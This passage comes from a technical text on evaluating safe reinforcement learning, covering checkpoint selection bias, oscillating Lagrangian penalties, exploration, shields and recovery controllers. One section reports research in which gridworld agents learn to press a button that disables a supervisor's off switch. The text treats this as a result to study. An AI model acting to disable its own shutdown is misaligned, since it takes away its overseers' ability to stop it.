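Tests with the same number of steps can contain different numbers of episodes. In one of Langlois and Everitt's environments, an episode lasts at most two steps, so 10,000 steps contain at least 5,000 episodes. In another, an episode can last 100 steps, so the same test may contain only 100 episodes. Even within one environment, policies that end their episodes sooner are tested on more episodes.

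The choice of horizontal axis also affects the comparison. Suppose one agent reaches its goal in 20 steps and another takes a longer route of 60 steps. After 1,000 such episodes, the first has had 20,000 steps of experience and the second 60,000, but a plot against episodes puts them at the same horizontal position. Shields can also create this difference, because an agent that avoids pits may survive longer in each episode.

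On a real machine, time may matter more than the number of episodes or steps. In the cart experiment, 120 training episodes took about 48,000 steps, or 40 minutes of operation. The total time, including evaluation and computation, was just under two hours.

The choice of measure on the vertical axis can also reverse a comparison. Lange and colleagues assigned a cost of 0.01 to an ordinary step and 1.0 to hitting the end of the track, which ended the episode. A cart that moved about uselessly for all 400 steps would have a total cost of 4.0, while one that crashed on its tenth step would have a total of about 1.1. The crash has the much lower total, but its average cost per step is about 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the cart that never crashed. Lange and colleagues plotted the average cost per step because their episodes varied in length.

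### A bias from the starting position

Evaluation scores are comparable only if the tests are about equally hard. The cart experiment did not meet this condition, because each evaluation episode began wherever the training episode had left the cart and the pole.

Before each evaluation, the program updated its neural network while the pole swung freely. The updates took longer as data accumulated. Early in training, the pole often still had some energy when the evaluation began, which made it easier to swing up. After about 200 episodes, the update took so long that the pole had almost stopped by the time the evaluation began.

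The average cost rose slightly between episodes 120 and 200 in all five runs. Lange and colleagues traced this to the harder starting positions, so the policies had not necessarily become worse. The five runs reached their lowest costs after 108, 107, 80, 97 and 74 training episodes. Lange and colleagues reported the average, about 93, as the number of episodes the method needed to find its best policy. Since the tests favoured earlier policies, the method may have needed more.

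Starting positions also explained some isolated spikes later in training. Most of these bad episodes had begun near the end of the track. When the researchers retested the same policies from several random positions, the policies performed about as well as those before and after them. The retested policies were still unreliable near the end of the track. If every test had started in the middle, the curve would have been smoother, but the researchers might have missed this weakness.

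Evaluating every checkpoint from the same set of varied starting positions avoids the drift. The set should include the difficult positions that the agent will face in use, even if they are rare in training.

### Collapse and fluctuation

A final score can be misleading when a method succeeds and then gets worse. In the cart experiment, most policies from about episode 100 to episode 200 kept the pole upright once they had raised it. After that, performance declined in all five runs, and this time the starting positions were not the main cause. Most of the later policies dropped the pole, let it lean too far or let the cart drift from the centre. Someone who saw only the policies at episode 500 might conclude that the method could not learn the task reliably. Based on the curve, stopping earlier seems better, and Lange and colleagues ended most of their later training runs at 200 episodes.

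A policy can also switch back and forth between two behaviours. Langlois and Everitt tested agents in a grid where a supervisor may stop the agent permanently before it reaches its goal. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the off switch. For Virtual Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, the average probability of pressing the button over 15 runs rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attributed this to unstable training, because individual runs fluctuated between pressing the button and not pressing it. Their summary of final behaviour lists the algorithm simply as not disabling the switch.

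They suspected the fixed learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1. With a fixed rate, the entries in the agent's table never settle completely. If the outcomes of an action are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, its estimated value continues to vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}} \approx 0.23\,\sigma .$$

When two actions have nearly equal values, this variation can change which one has the higher estimate. The greedy policy then switches actions, even though the estimates in the table have barely changed.

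### Why adjustable penalties can cause swings

Safe reinforcement learning has a further source of fluctuation in a popular way of enforcing cost budgets. *Lagrangian methods* subtract a penalty for cost from the return and adjust the size of the penalty during training. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return}] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total cost}] - d\right),$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. From time to time, the program compares the measured cost $C$ with the budget and updates the penalty:

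$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C-d)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ controls how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds its budget, making the agent more cautious, and falls when the agent stays below it.

An example shows why this can go on forever. Suppose an agent can choose between a bold policy, with a return of 100 and a cost of 40, and a cautious one, with a return of 70 and a cost of 10. The budget is 25, $\eta$ is 0.02 and $\lambda$ starts at 0.9. Without the constant $\lambda d$, which is the same for both, the bold policy scores $100 - 0.9 \times 40 = 64$ and the cautious one scores $70 - 0.9 \times 10 = 61$. The agent chooses the bold policy and exceeds the budget by 15, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.2. The scores are now 52 and 58, so the agent switches to the cautious policy. Its cost is 15 below the budget, so $\lambda$ returns to 0.9 and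 the cycle repeats.

Making $\eta$ smaller reduces the changes in $\lambda$ but does not stop the switching. The agent prefers the bold policy whenever $\lambda$ is below 1 and the cautious one whenever $\lambda$ is above 1. An agent that tossed a coin before each episode to choose between them would have an expected return of 85 and an expected cost of exactly 25. However, no value of $\lambda$ makes the coin toss better than both other policies, and all three are tied at $\lambda = 1$.

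Neural networks usually change more gradually, but they can swing for a related reason. The penalty rises while the cost is above the budget of 25, so it is highest just as the cost gets back down to the budget. The agent therefore keeps becoming more cautious, and the cost drops below the budget before the penalty starts to fall. Control systems that respond to the sum of past errors can overshoot in the same way.

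*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applied a standard engineering remedy by making the penalty also respond to the current excess cost and to how fast the cost was changing. This damped the swings in simulated robot tasks.

Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods apply to an average or random mixture of all the policies from training, not to the last policy. In the example, choosing at random between the saved policies meets the budget on average, but the last one has a cost of either 10 or 40. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves that the policies themselves converge for two modified methods. The proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold for large neural networks trained on noisy data, so the swings are still worth checking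 for in practice.

### Swings that cancel in the average

Averaging over runs can hide these swings completely. Suppose 30 runs all alternate between costs of 40 and 10, and at any checkpoint half of them are at 40 and the other half at 10. The mean cost is

$$\frac{15 \times 40 + 15 \times 10}{30} = 25$$

at every checkpoint. The plot shows a flat line exactly on the budget, although no policy in any run ever has a cost of 25. Half of the tested policies exceed the budget by 15.

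Even partial cancellation can hide the oscillation. If 17 runs are in one phase and 13 in the other, the mean alternates between 27 and 23, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A band from the lowest run to the highest would extend from 10 to 40, but it would look the same if half the runs stayed at 40 throughout and the other half at 10. Plotting a few individual runs as thin lines makes the difference obvious.

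Smoothing a curve over time can hide swings even in a single run. The average of two neighbouring checkpoints in the example is again 25. To prevent cautious policies from compensating for dangerous ones, a researcher can calculate how far each checkpoint exceeds the budget before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\; C_k-d),$$

where $C_k$ is the cost at checkpoint $k$ and $K$ is the number of checkpoints. In the example, this gives 7.5, while the ordinary average of $C_k - d$ is 0. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction in theoretical work, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Earlier guarantees for this family of methods had allowed a violation in one round to cancel against extra caution in another, and they proved one that does not.

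### Which checkpoint to report

Papers often have room for only one number per method. The simplest choice is the score of the last checkpoint, because the researcher can commit to that checkpoint before seeing any results. This score also represents what someone would get by training for the same length of time and using the final policy. However, if the policy's cost swings between 10 and 40 during training, the last checkpoint may meet the budget only because training happened to stop at the right moment.

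Averaging results over the last few checkpoints makes the reported value depend less on when training stops and reduces noise from the evaluation episodes. The average is a reasonable summary of return, but the average cost can be acceptable even when some of the policies are unsafe.

Papers on the Atari video games used to differ in what they reported, with some giving the performance of the best policy seen during training and others giving performance at the end. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) recommended averaging scores over the last 100 training episodes before each of several fixed points, from 10 million to 200 million video frames. This shows how quickly an agent learns and avoids selecting a lucky peak. Unlike the loop described above, it measures the agent while it is still exploring.

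Reporting the best checkpoint introduces a bias, because the highest score tends to belong to a policy that was lucky in its test. Consider 30 checkpoints that are all equally good. Each plays ten evaluation episodes, and the returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60. The average over ten episodes then has a standard error of $60/\sqrt{10} \approx 19$. The highest of 30 independent values from a bell curve is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint's score exceeds its true value by about

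$$2.04 \times 19 \approx 39 .$$

The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of episodes in each test:

| Episodes per test | Bias with 10 checkpoints | Bias with 30 checkpoints | Bias with 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 123 | 150 |
| 10 | 29 | 39 | 48 |
| 100 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A researcher could therefore raise the best score by testing more often, without changing the agent. Averaging over more runs would not correct this, because every run's best score is too high for the same reason. If all checkpoints shared the same luck, choosing between equal policies would add no bias, but their common score could still be too high or too low.

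The same bias can make unsafe policies appear to meet a cost budget. Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, all 30 checkpoints have an expected cost of 28, and the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 15. In a test of ten episodes, each checkpoint has about a 26% chance of averaging below 25. About eight checkpoints will therefore seem to be within the budget, and a researcher who picks the one with the highest return will report an unsafe policy as safe.

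### Testing the selected policy again

Choosing a checkpoint with one set of episodes and measuring it with a new set avoids selection bias in the reported result. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares eight methods on a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated quadrotor drone, with ten seeds per method. It selects one checkpoint for each seed using ten episodes per test, then tests the selected policy on 1,000 episodes. In the earlier example, a new test of that length would have a standard error of about 1.9. With 30 checkpoints, the two stages need 1,300 episodes per run, compared with 30,000 for testing every checkpoint on 1,000 episodes.

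The longer test matters most for rare violations. On the drone task, where the drone had to stay below a ceiling, Yun and colleagues included an ordinary learning algorithm with a large penalty for violations. In its worst seed, the selected policy broke this rule in two out of 1,000 episodes. A policy with that failure rate has a 98% chance of getting through ten episodes without a violation, so the short test could hardly have distinguished it from the methods that were safe in all 10,000 of their final episodes.

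Selecting a checkpoint also did not guarantee a safe policy. The Lagrangian method in the comparison was safe in 58.6% of its final drone episodes, and its worst seed was safe in none. The study does not establish whether these policies fluctuated during training. The described procedure gives no rule for weighing accurate flying against safety when selecting a checkpoint. The weighting could matter because a policy may follow the route closely by going above the ceiling.

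Testing the selected checkpoint a second time corrects its score, but that checkpoint may still not be the best one. Suppose one of 30 checkpoints is truly 20 points better than the rest, with the same noise as before. After ten episodes each, it will have the highest score only about one time in five, so the second test will usually give an accurate score for one of the 29 worse policies. If finding the best policy matters, it helps to include several candidates in the longer second test.

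Lange and colleagues retested five policies from the run that had produced their lowest cost. Each policy got five further tests of up to four minutes, starting from random positions with little or no energy in the pole. The policy from episode 74, which had originally ranked first, had raised the pole in 59 steps in its first test but needed about 70 on average in the new ones. The policy from episode 105 had also looked good at first, but in several of the longer tests it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it.

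The selected policy, from episode 134, raised the pole in about 71 steps, then kept it within the permitted range and held it steadier than the original winner did. Five tests are still few for judging reliability, because a policy with a 20% chance of dropping the pole in each test has a 33% chance of passing all five. Choosing the best of five candidates also introduces a little selection bias, so an unbiased estimate of the final winner's performance would require another set of tests.

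## Why exploration is switched off for evaluation

An agent has to explore to learn, but random actions usually lower its score. Researchers therefore tend to switch exploration off when they test a policy, so that the score better reflects what the agent has learned. But such a test leaves out the accidents that exploration causes, which may be the ones that matter most in safe reinforcement learning. Shields raise a similar problem, because an agent that looks safe with its shield may be dangerous without it.

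### Removing the randomness

Switching exploration off for an ε-greedy agent means setting ε to 0, so that the agent always follows its greedy policy. The environment remains as random as before. In a slippery gridworld, the agent can still slip into the wrong cell, so with the same greedy policy it may reach the goal in one evaluation episode and fall into a pit in the next.

The agent departs from its greedy policy on a share of $\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$ of its steps, rather than $\varepsilon$, because a random choice among four directions matches the greedy one a quarter of the time.

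Robots usually need continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Some learning algorithms calculate a single best action and add random noise to it during training. If the calculated angle is 2° to the left and the noise has a standard deviation of 3°, the robot steers to the right about a quarter of the time. In evaluation, the program leaves out the noise, so the robot steers 2° to the left.

Other algorithms, including PPO, learn a policy that is itself random. For continuous actions, the network typically outputs a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. Researchers can remove the randomness by always using the mean. With a few discrete actions, they can always use the most probable one, so an agent that goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time will always go left. Removing this randomness is a bigger change than leaving out added noise, because training optimised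 the random policy. It can even change whether the policy is safe.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated walking robots with and without exploration. The tests with exploration drew actions at random, as in training, to check a theorem about the random policy. The tests without exploration used the mean action, and their results are less noisy and give an idea of how the robot would perform in use.

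### What the switch is for

Random actions can hide what an agent has learned. This is especially true of Q-learning, whose update uses the highest Q-table entry for the next state regardless of what the agent does there. The table therefore estimates the value of the greedy policy, which is not the policy the agent follows during training. Setting ε to 0 for evaluation tests the greedy policy.

Switching exploration off also makes it easier to compare agents that explore by different amounts. Suppose two agents have learned identical tables, but one explores with ε at 0.36 and the other with ε at 0.05. Their route includes five steps beside a pit, and one of the four directions leads into it. The chance that a random action sends the first agent into the pit is

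$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.36}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.38,$$

compared with about 0.06 for the second. Going by training scores, the second agent would seem to have learned more. With ε at 0, both take the same route and have the same expected return. Any effect that exploration had on learning is still present in such a test. If the second agent explored too little to find a shortcut, its greedy policy will take the long way round.

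The third reason is that evaluation should match how the agent will be used. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* sets ε to 0 after training, so evaluating with ε at 0 matches the intended use. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that keeps learning after deployment, because it must keep exploring.

### The noise in the shielding experiment

In their gridworlds, Tappler and colleagues started with ε at 0.4 and multiplied it by 0.9999 after every training episode. After $k$ episodes, it was

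$$\varepsilon_k = 0.4 \times 0.9999^k .$$

The table shows how much randomness each test removed. The last column is based on the five steps beside a pit in the previous example and does not account for slipping or shields.

| Training episodes | ε | Non-greedy moves in 20 steps | Chance of a random move into the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 5.4 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 17% |
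| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 7% |
| 30,000 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2% |

The training policy therefore differs most from the tested policy at the first test and hardly at all at the last. Averaged over all 30,000 episodes, ε is about 0.13, so roughly one action in eight was random.

Early in training, switching off exploration may hardly reduce the number of falls, because the greedy policy may itself fall nearly every time. The average return in the zigzag gridworlds was about −100 at that stage, which Tappler and colleagues interpret as agents consistently falling into pits. An agent that wandered for the full 200 steps would also have a return of −100, so the violation plots are needed to tell the two apart. Switching off exploration probably makes the most difference to the number of falls later, when the greedy policy has become fairly good but ε is still large. In the fourth-smallest zigzag gridworld,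 the shielded agents reached an average return above 0 after about 10,000 episodes, when ε was still 0.15.

### Cliff walking

Switching exploration off can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. The standard example comes from *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. An agent has to cross a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right corner. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start without ending the episode. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

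The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. A more cautious route goes up to the top row, across and down again, which takes 17 steps for a return of −17. With exploration off, the agent doesn't fall on either route, so the edge route is better.

Sutton and Barto trained Q-learning and SARSA on this task with ε fixed at 0.1. Q-learning learned the edge route, and SARSA learned the cautious one. SARSA received more reward per episode while both were exploring.

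The reason is easy to check. With ε at 0.1, the agent makes a random move in any particular direction with probability 0.025. On the edge route, there are 11 cells, including the start, where one wrong move leads off the cliff. An agent that passes through each of them once has a chance of

$$1 - 0.975^{11} \approx 0.24$$

of falling. Each fall costs 100 points and means starting again. On the cautious route, only the starting cell is directly beside the cliff. The average returns follow from the rules of the grid:

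| Route | ε = 0 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −19 | about −50 |
| Along the top row | −17 | about −18 | about −22 |

The figure of −50 is approximate because it depends on what the agent does after a stray step away from the edge. The two routes are equally good when ε is about 0.015, so the cautious route would be better here even at 0.02, the value of ε at the end of the shielding experiment.

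SARSA differs from Q-learning in one term of its update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right],$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Sometimes that action is a random step off the cliff, so the estimates for cells near the edge go down. Q-learning uses the best action in $s'$ instead, and its estimates for those cells stay high no matter how often the agent falls from them.

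Langlois and Everitt describe exploration noise as one of several ways an agent's executed action can differ from the one its policy chose, along with a supervisor's override or a damaged motor. They prove that Q-learning, when it converges, learns the best policy for an environment without such interference. The usual form of SARSA takes the interference into account. Q-learning's policy is therefore the right one for a test with ε at 0, while SARSA's is better suited to training conditions. If ε gradually shrinks to 0 during training, SARSA also learns to take the edge route.

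Which result matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. Q-learning's route is better for an agent that will train in a simulator and then run without exploration, while SARSA is better for a robot that has to train beside a real cliff.

### Harm done while learning

The main objection to switching exploration off is that the test no longer measures the harm done during learning. On the edge route, an agent evaluated with ε at 0 has no falls, but the same agent falls about once every three episodes in training with ε at 0.1.

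The violation plots in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* also leave out violations during training if, as their captions indicate, they cover only the evaluated policies. Tappler and colleagues instead argue that a fully trained agent should hardly ever fall in these gridworlds, so an agent that learns faster should have fewer falls in total.

In the fourth-smallest zigzag gridworld, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 training episodes, and the unshielded agents needed about twice as long. If most episodes before that point ended in a pit, the shield prevented thousands of falls per run. Testing with ε at 0 might understate the shield's benefit, because the shield also blocks dangerous random moves during training, and the test has no random moves.

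But falls during training still need to be counted, not just estimated in this way. The first shield permits every action because there is no learned model yet. During the first 1,000 training episodes, the "shielded" agent is therefore as unprotected as the unshielded one, with ε close to 0.4. The method cannot prevent falls in this period, and a plot of evaluated policies leaves them all out.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, counted every violation during training instead. Their agent drives through a simulated city, where pedestrians block the shortest route at school time. Their shield estimates the safety of a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, before the agent begins it, whereas earlier shields of this type judged only the next action. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and plotted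 the running total of violations, averaged over ten seeds.

On one map, the vehicle had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action instead of taking the new one, so braking at the last moment could fail. All the methods reached a nearly optimal return there, so they would have looked about equally good if the researchers had compared only final returns. But compared with a shield that judged single actions, the new shield reduced the running total of violations by 75% when it learned its safety estimates during the run, and by 98% when it had learned them beforehand.

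The 98% figure depends on where the count begins. Ascari and colleagues count violations over the whole run but do not specify whether this includes pretraining. If the agent drove without protection to collect the data, some of its violations may have happened before the count began. The 75% reduction is more informative for someone starting from scratch, because in that version the learning and the counting began together.

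Daneshmand and colleagues' method has a separate recovery controller that takes over when a robot is in danger of falling. Compared with plain PPO, the method reduced training falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 on three simulated robots, or 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 when they included the falls from training the recovery controller. If several later training runs use the same controller, the true reduction lies somewhere in between.

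There is also a case for including exploration when measuring return. Patterson and colleagues point out that online reinforcement learning has no separate training phase, because the agent learns while it is in use. Its users therefore care about the reward it earns along the way. They average the return over all the steps of a run and call the result the *return rate*. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze got a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by 0.99 per step. By the end it reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of about 0.84 to 0.86. Its return rate was 0.827, because the average included its early wandering.

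By contrast, when an agent learns entirely in a simulator, crashes waste only computing time, and the safety of the final policy is what matters. The total number of crashes during training is a poor measure of that safety. An agent that crashed 500 times early in training and never again has a higher total than one that crashed 400 times at a steady rate, although the first is now much safer. A method that claims to make both learning and the final policy safe needs a count of violations during training and a separate test of the final policy.

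### Leaving a shield or recovery controller on

Switching exploration off does not settle whether a safety mechanism should stay on. The two choices are independent, and the studies above include an example of each combination:

| | Safety mechanism on | Safety mechanism off |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploration on** | Ascari and colleagues' training curves | Daneshmand and colleagues' tests with random actions |
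| **Exploration off** | Tappler and colleagues' tests of shielded agents | Daneshmand and colleagues' tests with mean actions |

Two numbers from different cells of this table are not directly comparable, even if both are labelled "evaluation return", so a paper has to state both choices.

Keeping the shield on makes sense if the agent will always have it, but the agent's own policy may be useless without it. Suppose a gridworld agent's table starts with zeros, and a shield prevents it from ever stepping into a certain pit. The entry for that step stays at 0. In Tappler and colleagues' experiment, the discount factor was 0.9 and each step cost 0.5, so the goal reward is worth very little from far away. At a distance of 60 steps, even the best route has a discounted return of

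$$100 \times 0.9^{59} - 0.5 \times \frac{1-0.9^{60}}{1-0.9} \approx -4.8 .$$

A well-trained agent would therefore assign a value of −4.8 to the correct action and 0 to the step into the pit. Without the shield, the greedy policy would choose the step into the pit. This could happen in any cell 30 or more steps from the goal if there are no intermediate rewards.

Learning with a shield can also make an agent less cautious. If a shield blocked every step off the cliff in Sutton and Barto's grid, SARSA would learn the route along the edge instead of the long route, because random moves near the edge would be harmless. If the shield were then removed and ε stayed at 0.1, the agent's average return would drop to about −50.

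Two versions of the same shield can give different results. During training, Tappler and colleagues' shield treats actions with unknown effects as harmless, because blocking them would prevent the agent from exploring. For permanent use after training, they propose a stricter shield that treats such actions as violations. The stricter shield might prevent more falls or block the only route to the goal, and tests with the training shields cannot show which will happen.

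With shields that change probabilities instead of blocking actions, it also matters whether researchers remove the randomness before or after applying the shield. Ascari and colleagues multiply the probability of each choice by its estimated chance of being safe, then rescale the products to add up to 1. Suppose a policy drives on with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4, and the estimated chances of safety are 0.5 and 1. The products are 0.3 and 0.4, so the shielded agent drives on about 43% of the time. If a researcher then picks the most probable choice, the agent always waits, whereas the most probable choice without the shield is to drive on.

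Daneshmand and colleagues give the two kinds of return separate names. Their recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its upright pose. The *main policy* $\pi$ is the one the agent is learning, and the *mixed policy* combines it with the recovery policy:

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{inside the safe region,} \\ \pi^{\text{rec}}(a \mid s) & \text{outside it.} \end{cases}$$

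The *mixed-policy return* is what the robot earns with the recovery controller available, and the *main-policy return* is what it earns on its own. They measured both near the end of training, with randomly drawn actions and ten seeds per robot:

| Robot | Mixed-policy return | Main-policy return | Share of steps under recovery control | Falls per episode without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
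| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 4.8% | 0.39 |

Without its recovery controller, Go1, a four-legged robot, lost about 11% of its return and fell in 39% of episodes. In training, with the controller on, it fell 911 times in 16 million steps, which is at most 0.06 falls per episode because no episode lasted more than 1,000 steps. Much of the robot's safety therefore depended on the controller, even though it was in charge less than 5% of the time. Daneshmand and colleagues intend to keep the controller on when the robot is in use, so for them the mixed-policy return is a legitimate measure of performance.

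They also prove a limit on how far the two returns can differ:

$$|J - J^{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta .$$

Here $J$ and $J^{\text{mix}}$ are the main-policy and mixed-policy returns, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\beta$ is the discounted share of time that the main policy, running alone, would spend outside the safe region. The limit is too loose to replace a test. For Go1, $\beta$ was about 0.032, which allows a difference in return of 6,400, while the measured difference was about 585. Researchers also cannot observe $\beta$ while the recovery controller is on, because the controller keeps returning the robot to the safe region.

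Turning off the recovery controller can reverse a ranking, much as turning off exploration does in cliff walking. Daneshmand and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, Recovery RL, modified to use the same recovery controller. On Go1, the modified Recovery RL fell about 1,750 times in training, compared with about 17,500 for plain PPO. In another batch of runs, with a slightly smaller safe region, they tested the final policies without the controller. The modified Recovery RL fell 1,593 times on average and PPO 1,113 times, and PPO had nearly twice the return.

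## When removing randomness changes whether a policy is safe

Exploration noise usually has no purpose once training ends, but some randomness can be part of a good policy. An agent with a cost budget may earn the most reward by taking a risky action some of the time and a safe one the rest of the time. Making such a policy deterministic for evaluation removes both kinds of randomness. The resulting policy can be safer than the one the agent learned, or it can exceed a budget that the learned policy met.

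### Why a budget can call for randomness

Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. If it takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$, so the best policy sets $p$ equal to the cost budget.

| Budget | Best policy | Expected reward and cost | Most likely action | Reward and cost of always taking it |
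|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Risky 40% of the time | 0.4 and 0.4 | Safe | 0 and 0 |
| 0.6 | Risky 60% of the time | 0.6 and 0.6 | Risky | 1 and 1 |

With a budget of 0.4, an agent that always takes its most likely action is safe but earns nothing. With a budget of 0.6, it incurs a cost of 1 and exceeds the budget. The only deterministic policy within either budget is to always take the safe action.

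An agent without a budget never needs to randomise, because the expected return of a random choice is an average over its options and can't exceed the return of the best one. But if there is a budget, the best option may exceed it when the agent always chooses that option, yet stay within it on average when the agent chooses it only some of the time.

Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) treats the general case. For a finite number of states and actions, let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The best policy solves a linear program:

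$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of an action, $d$ is the budget and $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The second line makes the agent act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

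A linear program like this one has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints. It has one constraint per state plus one for the budget, and every state the agent visits has at least one nonzero variable, so at most one state can have two. With a single budget, some optimal policy therefore randomizes between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

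Exploration noise, on the other hand, usually affects every state. A trained policy that is random everywhere is far more random than its budget requires, but you can't tell from the probabilities alone which of that randomness is useful. An agent that takes a risky action 40% of the time may be using exactly its full budget, or it may not have finished learning.

### Keeping a margin or relying on the noise

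The agent has learned to act with randomness present, even when the final policy doesn't need it. Suppose a robot drives beside a hazard zone for 40 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside the zone, with a cost budget of 25. Steering noise causes deviations from its intended path with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

If the intended path runs 5 cm outside the zone, the noise pushes the robot inside on about 16% of steps, for an expected cost of 6. Without the noise, the cost is 0. The robot learned to keep a margin because its steering was noisy, and it still keeps that margin when the noise is removed.

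If the path runs 1 cm inside the zone, the noise carries the robot out often enough that it is inside on only about 58% of steps. The expected cost is 23, which is within the budget. Without the noise, the robot is inside on all 40 steps and exceeds the budget.

### A limit that depends on the size of the noise

For continuous actions, researchers have proved limits on how much can change. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that train with noise and then run without it. They assume that the noise averages to zero and is independent from step to step. If $J_{\text{noisy}}$ and $J_{\text{det}}$ are the expected costs with and without noise, then

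$$|J_{\text{det}} - J_{\text{noisy}}| \le L\,\sigma\sqrt{d_A} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each component of the action, $d_A$ is the number of components, and $L$ is an upper bound on how strongly the expected cost responds to changes in the actions. $L$ can grow with the length of the episode. A bound of the same form applies to the return.

If a robot has four motors, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 50, removing the noise can change the expected cost by at most $50 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 10$. The policy is therefore guaranteed to meet a budget of 25 without noise if its expected cost with noise is 15 or less. A designer could train against this stricter budget, but would sacrifice some reward if the true gap is smaller than 10.

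Halving the noise halves the limit but makes learning harder. The agent learns by comparing the results of slightly different actions, and when the actions hardly differ, it is hard to tell which was better by more than chance. In Montenegro and colleagues' guarantee, the number of training iterations needed grows with $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the noise quadruples the training. They acknowledge that noise as small as their theory recommends may be impractical.

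Hard safety boundaries are a more serious difficulty. In the hazard-zone example, moving the intended path by a millimetre across the boundary changes the noiseless cost from 0 to 40. No finite $L$ can bound a jump like that, so the limit doesn't apply. Wind or other randomness in the environment can smooth out the jump, but $L$ may still be so large that the limit is useless. The limit also doesn't help in the one-step example, where the agent has only two discrete actions.

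### The execution gap

In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) prove a different limit for constraints on an episode's final state. Their example is a simulated hybrid truck that must end its trip with a battery charge between 54.8% and 55.2%. The violation is the distance from the final charge to this band, or zero inside it.

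Let $\bar\xi$ be the average violation with noise and $\xi_{\text{det}}$ the violation without it. Their "execution gap" theorem states that

$$\xi_{\text{det}} \le \bar\xi + \frac{1}{2}\,C \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t$ is the total variance of the noise at step $t$ and $C$ is a limit on the curvature of the function that turns a sequence of actions into a final charge.

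Distance to a band is a convex function, so the violation of the *average* final charge can't exceed the average violation. The rest of the proof bounds the difference between the average final charge and the charge that the truck reaches without noise. If the final charge is a linear function of the actions, errors in opposite directions cancel and the two charges are equal, so $C$ is 0 and removing the noise can't increase the average violation. If the final charge is a curved function of the actions, the errors don't cancel completely, and the difference is at most half the curvature times the total variance.

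Battery losses are a simple example of curvature because they grow roughly with the square of the current. Alternating between high and low power therefore wastes more energy than steady power with the same average. Suppose the noise in each of 5,000 steps changes the final charge by about 0.001 percentage points in a random direction and wastes another 0.0001 points on average. The random changes largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation of $0.001 \times \sqrt{5000} \approx 0.07$ points, but the waste adds up to 0.5 points.

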